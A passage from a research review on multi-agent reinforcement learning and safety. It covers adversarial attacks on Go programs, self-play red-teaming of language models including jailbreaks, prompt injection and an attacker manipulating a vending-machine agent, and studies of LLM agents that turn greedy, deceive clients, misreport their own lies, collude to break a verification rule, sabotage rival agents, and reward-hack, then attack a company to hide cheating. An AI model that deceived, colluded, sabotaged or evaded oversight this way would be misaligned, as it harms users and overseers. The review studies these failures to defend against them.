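| KataGo trained on attack positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring attack by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
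| Nine-round arms race | Ring attack by an outside attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring attack by an outside attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the arms race, each defender quickly learned to beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time, but the next attacker usually found a variation that worked. The variations differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it, and humans find them all about equally easy to handle. The defenders seem to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea.

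The defences did make attacks harder. The outside attacker in the table needed less than 5% of the defender's training computation to win 81% of games at 512 visits, but it won at most 4% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. In the arms race, looking for attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Robustness therefore depended mainly on how many different exploits the researchers had enough computation to find.

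Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is responsible. An opponent with the same strength and habits gives an agent little reason to explore. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using equilibrium-seeking methods that have worked in poker and the board game Stratego, but they tested neither. The newest network in their experiments dates from May 2024, so it is unclear whether today's Go programs are still vulnerable to these attacks.

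### Attackers outside the contest

An attacker can be a neutral agent rather than an opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained neutral agents to make a victim fail at a task in which they had no part. Some tests used battles in the video game StarCraft II, with extra units that fought for neither side. Others used simulated traffic, where the attackers were other cars on the road. The attackers had no access to the victims' rewards, so the researchers rewarded them for visible signs that the victims were failing, such as damage or delay.

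In four StarCraft scenarios, the victims' win rate fell from at least 95% to 10% or less. In the driving tests, the victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12% on a simulated motorway and from 72% to 28% at a junction. In these attacks, the third party causes the harm rather than suffering it. An equilibrium between the two armies would not have protected the victims, because it covers only what those armies might do.

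Retraining the victims helped them against attackers but made them much weaker when they were not under attack. Peng and colleagues trained them against three neutral attackers whose policies stayed fixed. The victims' win rate under attack rose from 0% to 80%, while their win rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%. Their training had not converged by the end, so a better schedule might have reduced that loss. In the Go arms race, for example, the defenders spent 82% of their games on ordinary self-play to preserve their general skill.

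An existing defence called PATROL did better in a StarCraft battle with one victim and one attacker, where the victim won 82% of games under attack and 98% otherwise. When the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them, the victim's win rate under attack dropped to 38%.

### Must an agent meet an exploit to resist it?

If designers forbid an exploitative strategy throughout self-play training, the ban also applies to the opponent, which is a copy of the learner. The learner therefore never faces the strategy and never learns to defend against it. After release, it meets opponents that are not bound by the ban. For instance, a pricing agent that never faced a rival selling below cost to drive it out of the market might respond badly when one appears.

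KataGo is the best evidence for this worry. Nobody banned the ring attack, but it seems to have come up too rarely in self-play for KataGo to learn to counter it, and the weakness remained after a huge amount of training. A ban would make such a weakness much more likely, because it would remove even the rare examples.

A rule that stays in force after training can cause a different problem by taking away moves the agent needs to defend itself. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied small games in which an adversary removed some of one player's legal moves. In a simplified form of poker, the player roughly broke even before the restrictions, gaining 0.05 points per hand. It lost 0.58 points per hand when the restrictions applied only after training, and 2.65 when training continued under them. The additional training probably increased the loss because the opponent was learning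 too and could take advantage of the player's forced moves.

Kujur's adversary chose the most damaging restrictions, which someone writing a safety rule would not do. A less targeted restriction can be almost harmless. In a chase on a small grid, a player that could never move up scored as well as before because it found other routes. When the adversary chose which move to remove in each position, the player's average score fell from 0.70 to −0.58. How much a rule harms an agent therefore depends on whether it restricts the agent's moves when the agent has the most to lose, and an opponent that knows the rule may be able to create those situations.

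An agent has to face an exploit in training to learn to resist it, but it doesn't have to use that exploit against anyone after release, which limits the argument for exploring exploits. Designers could train a separate attacker, let it try any strategy in simulation, and release only the agent that learned to resist it. Developers of language models have started to do something similar.

### Training language models against an attacker

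Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. One common attack on language models is the jailbreak, a message that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. Another is the prompt injection, which places an outsider's instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for someone else.

Developers have usually collected a fixed set of attacks and trained the model to resist them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead had one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers it, and a separate model judges the result. In the main part of the reward, the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing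 those, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues prove that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender would answer every possible prompt safely. They score a refusal as zero and an unsafe answer as negative. If the defender would answer even one prompt unsafely, the attacker would do best by sending prompts of that kind, and the defender's average score would be negative. The defender could then raise its score to zero by refusing everything, so the two policies would not be at an equilibrium.

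Like the guarantee for Go, this one depends on an equilibrium that training may never reach. Here, "safe" means only that the judge model scores the answer as safe.

Training against a learning attacker through self-play worked better than training on fixed attacks. On one set of difficult jailbreaks, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers 74% of the time before either kind of training. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to about 51%, and self-play reduced it to 37%. The model trained on fixed attacks became nearly perfect against those attacks but did worse on new ones.

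Freezing the defender was also a problem because it made the attacks less varied. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play.

Self-play did much less against an attacker that planned over several messages. Its success rate fell only from 76% to 66%.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compares Liu and colleagues' method with one that trains the attacker and the defender as separate models. Four adaptive attackers succeeded 45% to 62% of the time against the original model, 23% to 41% after training with Liu and colleagues' method, and 7% to 25% against the defender trained with a separate attacker. Compared with Liu and colleagues' method, training with a separate attacker made the defender much stronger against three of the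 attackers and slightly weaker against the fourth.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, report even lower attack success rates for a method in which one model again plays both roles. None of six attacks succeeded more than 3% of the time against their version of Qwen2.5-7B. But results from different papers are hard to compare. One widely used automated attack succeeded 80% of the time against the undefended model in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, but only about 31% of the time in Liu and colleagues' tests of a model with the same name and size.

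### GPT-Red

In the largest experiment of this kind, OpenAI trained an attacker using about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). The attacker earned a reward for causing a genuine failure. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and still finishing their original task, which discouraged them from just stopping work.

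A smaller, controlled experiment tested whether the attacker needs to keep learning. The researchers trained defenders against a frozen language model, a frozen model that could first test its attacks on the defender, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, but adding many different defenders kept its attacks varied. This gives some support to Tseng and colleagues' suggestion about training with varied populations, though the setting was very different.

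OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In tests that held out strong attacks, whole datasets or an entire type of task from its training, the new model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. In scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against it, and none of the human competitors' attacks worked. On one especially hard category of attack, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attempts, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had not trained against a strong automated attacker. The two models differ in other ways too, so training against GPT-Red may not explain all of the improvement.

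These tests are incomplete by the standard of the Go experiments. KataGo's defences did well against existing attackers but failed when researchers trained new ones against the finished program. GPT-Red could adjust its attacks by querying GPT-5.6, but it had been trained only with models up to GPT-5.5. An equivalent test would continue GPT-Red's training against GPT-5.6 and measure whether its success rate recovers. Wallace and colleagues themselves describe robustness as "far from solved".

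Using a separate attacker lets designers choose where harmful exploration happens. For example, GPT-Red's training tasks included stealing simulated private data. The finished attacker is still an exploitative policy that works outside the simulator. OpenAI tested it on an office vending machine managed by an AI agent. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, and it also met its goal of cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI therefore has to control who can use GPT-Red. Liu and colleagues' method makes access harder to control, because the defender that a developer would release is the same network that learned to attack.

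Adversarial training can also protect only agents that can learn a defence. KataGo, a driving program and a language model can all train against an attacker, but the buyers in most pricing simulations do not learn at all. Letting the sellers practise collusion would not make those buyers harder to overcharge, so robustness is no reason to allow it.

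## What do language-model agents learn when trained alongside one another?

In red-teaming, developers set language models against each other. Agents built on these models also meet in ordinary work, where one might negotiate with another company's agent, check another agent's code or bid against a rival agent for a contract. Both sides can often gain by dealing fairly, but each may gain more by taking advantage of the other.

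Language-model agents can learn from encounters with one another in several ways. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. An agent can also rewrite its own instructions after seeing how a contest went, or keep a record of earlier rounds and read it before the next one. In experiments, each of these methods has produced behaviour the designers did not want.

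### The drift to greedy play

In a social dilemma, each player has a short-term reason to be selfish, but everyone ends up worse off if all the players are selfish. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained pairs of language models on three such games. The first was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player scores highest by defecting against a cooperator, but two cooperators score more than two defectors. The researchers removed the game's name and relabelled the actions A and B so that the models could not simply rely on text about it from their earlier training.

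In the second game, the players divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. The third, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends a message, then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If they claim more coins than there are, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims.

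Suppose there are ten coins, each worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. If both players claim all ten, each gets five, so they score 50 and 5 points, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand claims nothing, the other gets all ten coins and scores 100 points, an average of 50. The players get new hands every round, so over a long game both do best by telling the truth and letting the player with the winning hand take all the coins.

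Piche and colleagues adapted GRPO, a common method for training language models by reinforcement learning. The models play a group of complete games that start from the same random conditions. For each move, the method adds up the player's discounted rewards from that point on and subtracts the average for the other games in the group. Training makes the move more likely if this difference, called the advantage, is positive and less likely if it is negative. Each player's update uses only its own rewards and treats the other player as part of the environment.

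Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they at first earned more than two constant defectors would, but lost this advantage as they trained. In the other two games, the Qwen models cooperated a little better for a while before becoming greedy, whereas the Llama and Gemma models played poorly at first and became greedy without this improvement. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents reported their hands honestly but still claimed every coin.

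Language models start with cooperative habits from human text and earlier training, but the agents lost these habits even though nobody had rewarded them for hurting a partner. Two greedy agents mostly hurt themselves, but a greedy agent can exploit a more trusting one. To test this, Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model in Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one. It sometimes misstated the rules. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model went along with this. A single training run against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, had a similar result.

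### Advantage alignment

The simplest remedy is to reward each agent for the pair's total score. In Trust-and-Split, agents that Piche and colleagues trained this way earned 49.9 points per round with each other, almost the maximum. But against greedy agents they earned only 17.5, while their opponents earned 50.6.

Advantage alignment, which Duque and colleagues first developed for small neural networks, keeps each agent's own reward but changes how the agent learns from it. Ordinary training weights a move at time t by the agent's own advantage, A¹ₜ. Advantage alignment replaces this weight with

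A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

where the sum runs over all earlier moves k. A²ₜ is the other player's advantage at time t, so it is positive if the move helped that player. The sum measures how well the agent itself has been doing, with recent moves counting most. The constant β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose a generous move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner, and β and γ are both 1. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to 2, the weight is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, and training makes the move more likely. If they add up to −2, the weight is −1 − 3 × 2 = −7, and training makes it less likely. The agent therefore learns to be generous when the game has been going well for it and to stop when the game has been going badly. The method's derivation assumes that the partner chooses more valuable actions more often, so an agent that makes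 cooperation valuable to its partner will get more cooperation.

Piche and colleagues also had each agent play some games against earlier versions of itself. The table compares the average rewards per round of their trained agents with those of simple greedy and cooperative players.

| Pairing | Dividing items without messages | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
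| Two advantage-alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage alignment against greedy | 82.0 against 86.5 | 26.2 against 30.0 |
| Advantage alignment against always cooperative | 134.0 against 102.7 | 44.9 against 37.1 |
| Always cooperative against greedy | 68.3 against 141.7 | 17.5 against 50.6 |

The new agents cooperated fairly well with each other and lost little to greedy opponents, but they also exploited partners that cooperated unconditionally.

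Piche and colleagues then froze an advantage-alignment agent and trained a new selfish agent against it. KataGo's defences failed a similar test, but here the new agent found no profitable exploit and learned to cooperate. Two-player bargaining is much simpler than Go, though, and the test doesn't rule out an exploit that this agent missed.

Every run without the extra term ended in greedy play. In the game without messages, removing the stored opponents cut the average reward from about 111 to 83, roughly what greedy agents earn. Even with the full method, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. All the successes came from one model family, Qwen2.5. When another model, Olmo 3, was trained with the same settings, training broke down and its output became malformed. The method also requires information about how each move affected the other player's rewards. A laboratory that trains both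 agents has this information, but competing companies would not normally share it.

None of these games includes a third party. If the two players were sellers, cooperating would mean keeping prices high, and each seller could punish the other's price cut by withdrawing cooperation. Advantage alignment might then teach the sellers a reward-punishment scheme, while greedy play would bring prices down for buyers. A training method that helps agents cooperate may therefore help or harm outsiders, depending on what they cooperate to do.

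### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Agents can also become more deceptive without any change to their weights. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that competed for contracts and then revised their own written instructions. In one of 50 scenarios, a client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other could finish in 10 days but would charge $6,500. Neither can honestly claim to meet both conditions, but the client sees only what the bidders write.

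After a session of five rounds, an agent reviewed both bidders' actions and the results, wrote down a lesson, and used it to change its instructions. Each agent did this only once, so the experiment compares behaviour before and after one revision and doesn't follow a strategy over many generations.

One copy of GPT-4o played the client, and another acted as an auditor, comparing each bidder's statements with its true costs and abilities. Ying and colleagues calculated three measures from the auditor's reports. The deception rate is the share of sessions with at least one false claim, deception intensity is the average number of distinct false claims per session, and deception density is the share of turns that contain a false claim. If an agent makes four different false claims in a five-turn session, two in the first turn and one each in the third and fourth, the session counts as deceptive,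 contributes a 4 to the intensity average, and has a density of 60%. Two human experts who checked a sample of 50 sessions agreed closely with the auditor.

Before revising anything, the agents already made false claims in 84% to 94% of sessions, under neutral instructions that only told them to highlight their strengths and did not mention deception. Revision made false claims more frequent in all six models, as this table for the same instructions shows.

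| Model | Contests won, before and after | Turns with a false claim, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |

The jump in wins is harder to interpret. The "before" figures match those from contests in which each bidder sent a single proposal. The client had to choose one of two bidders in these contests, yet the reported win rates for both positions were 12% or lower. The revised agents could also have won more because they became more persuasive in general, whether honestly or not. The results show that agents that became more successful also became more deceptive, but they do not show how much of the success came from deception.

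In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues steered the revision towards either honesty or deception. They then tried strategies from one scenario in the other nine. Gemini and Qwen agents won every new contest after revision towards deception, while Qwen won 67% after revision towards honesty. They conclude that deceptive strategies transfer more easily to new situations.

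But the "honest" agents still made false claims in about 40% of their turns. Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four after a neutral revision. Ying and colleagues describe the higher count as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires. By the paper's definition, though, it counts false claims, which these agents made in fewer turns. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how a truthful bidder would have done. Ying and colleagues also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that agents using a different strategy could not displace it. Testing that would require a population of agents and many rounds of revision.

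In the experiment, self-reports became less useful under this kind of pressure. After neutral revision, the agents identified all of their own statements that the auditor had marked as deceptive, but after deception-guided revision, Gemini missed 33% of such statements and Qwen missed 30%. A developer relying on self-reports would have missed the most lies among the agents that had adapted to lying.

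### Does collusion outlast its cause?

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether removing the reward is enough to stop agents from using a harmful strategy that they learned because it was rewarded. The test used a game that Shi and colleagues had designed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each check a piece of computer code for errors and then decide whether to accept the other's work. The rules allow them to accept it only after reading the complete log of the other agent's check. Each log is at least 2,000 characters long, but a message can hold only 200, so the agents can comply only by rejecting everything.

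The agents earn 10 points for correctly judging whether the work is right. Since it usually is, accepting it usually earns the points. Cahyono counts a round as collusive if both agents accept without the log. The agents' weights never change, but the agents remember earlier rounds because the whole record, including their messages, private reflections and reasons for each verdict, remains in the text they read.

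Cahyono let pairs of agents play until they had colluded twice, saved the record, and restarted the game from that point under different conditions. Cahyono collected 15 such records from each of three models. The table shows the percentage of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

| Change after collusion began | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
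| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each violation | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| One agent replaced, no reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both memories wiped, no reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the behaviour but not to maintain it. The penalty was a weak deterrent partly because it was too small. Accepting correct work earned 10 points and rejecting it earned none, so a 10-point fine only made the two choices equal.

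Replacing one agent with a fresh copy, under the old name, ended joint collusion when there was no reward. The remaining agent still broke the rule by accepting unverified work, 73% of the time with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini, while the newcomer never did. When the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept unverified work too. Gemini pairs colluded within five rounds in 13 of 15 runs when one experienced agent remained, compared with 4 of 15 when both were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model.

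Cahyono's agents learned to treat a summary as enough evidence to accept someone's work, a lesson that applies to any partner. By contrast, the pricing agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited had learned strategies that worked only with their training partners.

In some models, the agents' record of the game kept the collusion going. Deleting only the past messages ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna and cut it to 45% for Gemini, but DeepSeek continued at 100%. Deleting only the private reflections had little effect on any model. In a small follow-up, GPT-6-Luna agents could remember only their last five rounds after the reward stopped. Their collusion faded as the rewarded rounds dropped out of memory, and there was none after the third round. With a full memory, it continued at 72% for all ten rounds.

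Making the rule possible to follow was the most reliable fix. When Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit and planted errors in Bob's work, Alice accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces across the three models. The agents also had not become dishonest in general. In a separate test, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether they had received the full log, and their partner would be fined if they said no. All 60 answers from colluding agents were truthful.

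This is a mild form of collusion, in which agents relax an impossible rule and mostly approve correct work. Cahyono also selected pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds, which may be unusually persistent. On a different task that involved searching databases, telling GPT-6-Luna that the reward had stopped nearly ended the behaviour. The results still suggest that operators who find a group of agents breaking a rule should check what the agents remember before assuming that a new reward or team member will fix the problem.

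### Harm without training for it

Agents can also harm each other in a situation that nobody trained them for. In its 2026 study of multi-agent systems, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model a shared Python program. It told each copy to convert the program into a different language, without mentioning the other copies, so only one could succeed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each of several models and watched each episode for up to four hours.

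With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. In 98% of episodes with Claude Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed to a truce, often after explaining their instructions to each other and asking for a human to step in. In most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended when one agent locked the others out or did not end at all. In other runs, all but one agent gave up.

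Some Mythos agents locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce, so a developer who scored only the final outcome would miss the earlier damage. A truce can also favour one side. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to compare the speed of the three versions and keep the fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had looked for tests that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for.

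Each agent had been given a reasonable task. The harm came from the combination of tasks and from the agents' general habit of persisting until their task was done. Anthropic found that more capable models were not always more cooperative and could take forceful action sooner.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) describes the cause as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its trainers never intended. The agents had cheated on a test, discussed the hardest questions on an unauthorised message board, then attacked the company to hide the cheating. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident, notes that by OpenAI's account, agents had used such boards in training since May. The unauthorised communication may have originated in training alongside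 other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses difficult tasks that gave the agents no safe way to stop. OpenAI says that it has patched most of the reward hacks it has seen, but that some still get through.

### Penalising the path

When a reward depends only on the final result, an agent that cheats or does damage along the way can earn as much as one that solves the problem properly. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) adds a second signal for the actions themselves. The paper considers agents that make phone calls for people. Such an agent might settle a billing dispute but call someone outside business hours or skip a required identity check, and breaking these rules can even make success more likely.

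The method uses a fixed program to check every action against written rules. If an action breaks a rule, the program subtracts a penalty, and training lowers the probability of that action in that situation. If the agent does something a rule requires, such as checking an account before changing it, the program adds a small credit. The agent still receives its usual reward for completing the task. The method scales the task reward and the rule-based score separately before combining them, so that neither outweighs the other.

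The second signal also helps when the agent keeps failing. Like the training in Piche and colleagues' experiments, this method compares attempts within a group. If four attempts all fail and earn zero, none differs from the average, so the agent learns nothing. If one of them also runs a destructive command and loses 1 point, the average falls to −0.25. That attempt is 0.75 below average and the other three are 0.25 above it, so training can discourage the command even though no attempt succeeded.

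Li and Shi tested the method on TerminalBench, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a real computer system. Agents trained only on results committed 3.71 violations per episode, such as deleting files or databases. With the path penalty, this fell to 0.66. The agents also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so they had not just become passive. On simpler customer-service and system-administration tasks, the full method brought violations close to zero without reducing success.

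A penalty can easily go wrong. Without a reward for finishing the task, an agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing, and in Li and Shi's tests task success then fell to zero in every run. They call this the inaction trap and offer four rules for avoiding it:

- Penalise specific bad actions, and never a lack of progress.
- Keep the reward for results as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action.
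- Make sure the agent actually tries the correct action early in training, if necessary by showing it examples, and define both actions so that it cannot fake compliance.

The TerminalBench result comes from a small model, with 4 billion parameters, that succeeded 10% of the time with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. A stronger model would have more ways to achieve its goal, and perhaps more ways to get around a rule. Li and Shi wrote the rules by hand and chose ones that a program can check with certainty. They advise against using another language model as the judge, because the agent may learn to fool it.

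They also trained one agent at a time, so the experiments did not test harm that depends on what several agents do. In Trust-and-Split, a program could easily flag the false claim that scissors beat rock. Claiming all ten coins is harder to flag, because it is a legal move that is right for the player with the winning hand and greedy for the other. Two sellers that both charge the monopoly price are even harder to flag, because neither price breaks a rule on its own.

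The method also requires the agent to commit some violations before it can learn to avoid them. The program that detects a destructive command doesn't block it, and training only makes the agent less likely to repeat it. These violations do no harm in a simulator or a disposable copy of a computer system. But an agent that learns from real phone calls, as Li and Shi intend, would have to call some people at the wrong hour before it learned to stop, unless its starting examples had already taught it not to.

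## How do safe-exploration methods restrict what several agents try?

The rule penalty that Li and Shi tested has a fixed size, which someone must choose in advance. If it is too small, the agent breaks the rule whenever the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty, and if it is too large, the agent may do very little. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning more often set a limit on total harm and have the algorithm adjust the penalty to keep harm within that limit. They also use shields, which block actions before the agent takes them, and penalties for behaving unlike people.

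### A limit on harm and a price for exceeding it

All methods that set a limit on harm need a cost function, which assigns each state-action pair a number for the harm it does, separate from the reward. J_R is a policy's expected sum of discounted rewards, and J_C is its expected sum of discounted costs. The agent's task is to maximize J_R while keeping J_C at or below a limit d.

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price, λ. The agent maximises

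J_R − λ (J_C − d)

and after each round of training the algorithm updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

The penalty weight rises while the agent's cost is above the limit, falls while the cost is below it, and never becomes negative. The constant η sets how quickly the weight changes. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) calls this an idealised template, because real algorithms have to estimate both totals from samples.

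Suppose a warehouse robot can follow a fast policy, with 100 deliveries and 30 bumps into shelves per shift, or a careful one, with 80 deliveries and 5 bumps. The limit is 10 bumps, η is 0.03, λ starts at zero, and the robot always uses the policy with the higher score.

| Round | λ | Score of fast policy | Score of careful policy | Bumps in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 30 |
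| 2 | 0.6 | 88 | 83 | 30 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 76 | 86 | 5 |

The first update adds 0.03 × (30 − 10) = 0.6 to λ, which isn't enough to change the robot's choice. The second adds another 0.6, and the robot switches to the careful policy.

Five bumps is below the limit, so λ starts to fall, and once it drops below 0.8 the fast policy scores higher again. With these numbers the robot ends up alternating between one fast shift and four careful ones, an average of exactly 10 bumps per shift. A real policy changes more gradually, so the swings would usually be smaller. But the limit still applies only to the average, and here one shift in five has three times that many bumps.

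### Why agents break the limit while they learn

The robot exceeded its limit in two shifts before the penalty λ was high enough to stop it. The Lagrangian method relies on such violations because λ rises only in response to harm that has already happened.

The agent also has to learn which actions are costly. A robot that has never hit a shelf has no data on what leads to a collision, so its cost estimates start too low. It then favours actions with low estimated costs, including those whose cost it has underestimated. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) found that agents in simulated navigation tasks with rare costs underestimated those costs early in training and exceeded the cost limits. Li and colleagues consider poor cost estimates a bigger obstacle in those tasks than the way the agents explored.

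A third cause is that a limit on the target policy does not automatically restrict the behaviour policy, which the agent follows while it explores. Li and colleagues therefore designed COX-Q, a single-agent method that also limits exploration. While the estimated cost is below the limit, the agent explores towards higher reward, but takes a smaller step if a full step would push the cost over the limit. When the estimated cost is above the limit, the agent looks for changes that both raise the reward and lower the cost.

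Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on a simulated car in three traffic scenarios, with a cost limit close to zero. During about half a million training steps, the car collided or left the road 1,123 to 1,794 times, depending on the scenario. A version with less restricted exploration did so 3,215 to 3,837 times. In 2,000 test runs after training, the COX-Q car collided 12 times at an intersection, 21 times at a T-junction and 99 times while overtaking. A car that learned this way on public roads would have had over a thousand accidents before it became fairly safe. Each method was trained only once per scenario, so small differences between methods mean little.

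Agents can also meet a limit on average cost and still be unsafe at particular moments. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, require agents to satisfy the constraint in every state they visit. The algorithm must therefore find the states from which the agents can remain safe indefinitely. For example, a car heading for a wall too fast to brake in time hasn't hit anything yet, but no later action can keep it safe.

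### Agents that update in turn

A constrained Markov game adds cost functions, and limits on those costs, to an ordinary Markov game. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) studies a version in which all agents share one reward but each has its own costs and limits. An agent's immediate cost depends on the current state and its own action, but other agents can raise its later costs by changing the state. For example, a car that runs a red light may hit nothing but cause a traffic jam that endangers other cars a minute later.

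The simplest extension gives each agent its own λ for each limit. Gu and colleagues call their version MAPPO-Lagrangian, after MAPPO, a standard method for training cooperating agents.

Cost estimates, like reward estimates, go out of date when the other agents are learning too. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow aisle, and each has usually waited for the other. Each may conclude that going first is safe, but if both switch to that policy at the same time, they collide.

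Gu and colleagues' main method, MACPO, reduces this risk by making agents update in turn and in small steps. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The agents act under their current policies, and the algorithm estimates how their actions affect the shared reward and each agent's costs.
2. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
3. The first agent looks for the policy that most improves the expected team reward. The new policy must stay close to the old one, and its predicted cost must stay within the agent's limit.
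4. Each later agent does the same, taking into account the new policies of the agents before it.

The set of policies close enough to the old one is the trust region. MACPO measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π′) = Σₐ π(a) log [π(a)/π′(a)]

This measure is zero if policies π and π′ give every action the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. The single-agent method behind MACPO, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), also uses a trust region, because data from an old policy are reliable only for evaluating similar policies.

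Gu and colleagues prove an upper bound on each agent's cost after an update:

new cost ≤ old cost + predicted change + ν × (total change in all agents' policies)

An agent's change in policy is measured as the largest KL divergence between its old and new policies in any state, and ν is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest amount by which a single action can change the agent's expected cost. The factor 4γ/(1 − γ)² is 360 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 39,600 when γ is 0.99, so with γ at 0.99 the agents can guarantee safety only by changing their policies by tiny amounts. Agents that update earlier also leave less room for later agents to change their policies.

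If the agents obey these conditions, the team reward never falls and every agent stays within its limits after every update. The practical version can't check every state, so it averages over a sample and uses approximations. As a result, it sometimes produces a policy that breaks a limit. When that happens, it takes a step that only reduces the cost. Li and Azizan add that such methods generally assume the agents start within their limits.

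In tests on simulated robots, where each agent controlled some of a robot's joints, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both brought the cost of hitting unsafe areas close to zero, even when they started from unsafe policies. Neither earned more reward on any task than HAPPO, which ignores costs.

The proof does not show that the agents reach a stable outcome, and it assumes they share a reward. Rival sellers, for example, would have little reason to wait their turn or accept an update chosen for their joint benefit.

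### What recent methods gain and give up

Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, argue that cooperating agents often break limits because they lack information about what the others will do next. In their method, each agent learns to predict whether it will incur a cost within the next few steps. If the predicted risk is high enough, the agent posts a message on a shared blackboard with a summary of its state, its intentions and whether it will give way. The other agents read up to three of these messages before they act. The method then trains the agents with a Lagrangian penalty.

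The table shows results for four tasks in which simulated robots had to move quickly without breaking a speed limit. The cost limit was 25 per episode. Rewards and final costs are averages over the tasks, and the last two columns give the range across tasks.

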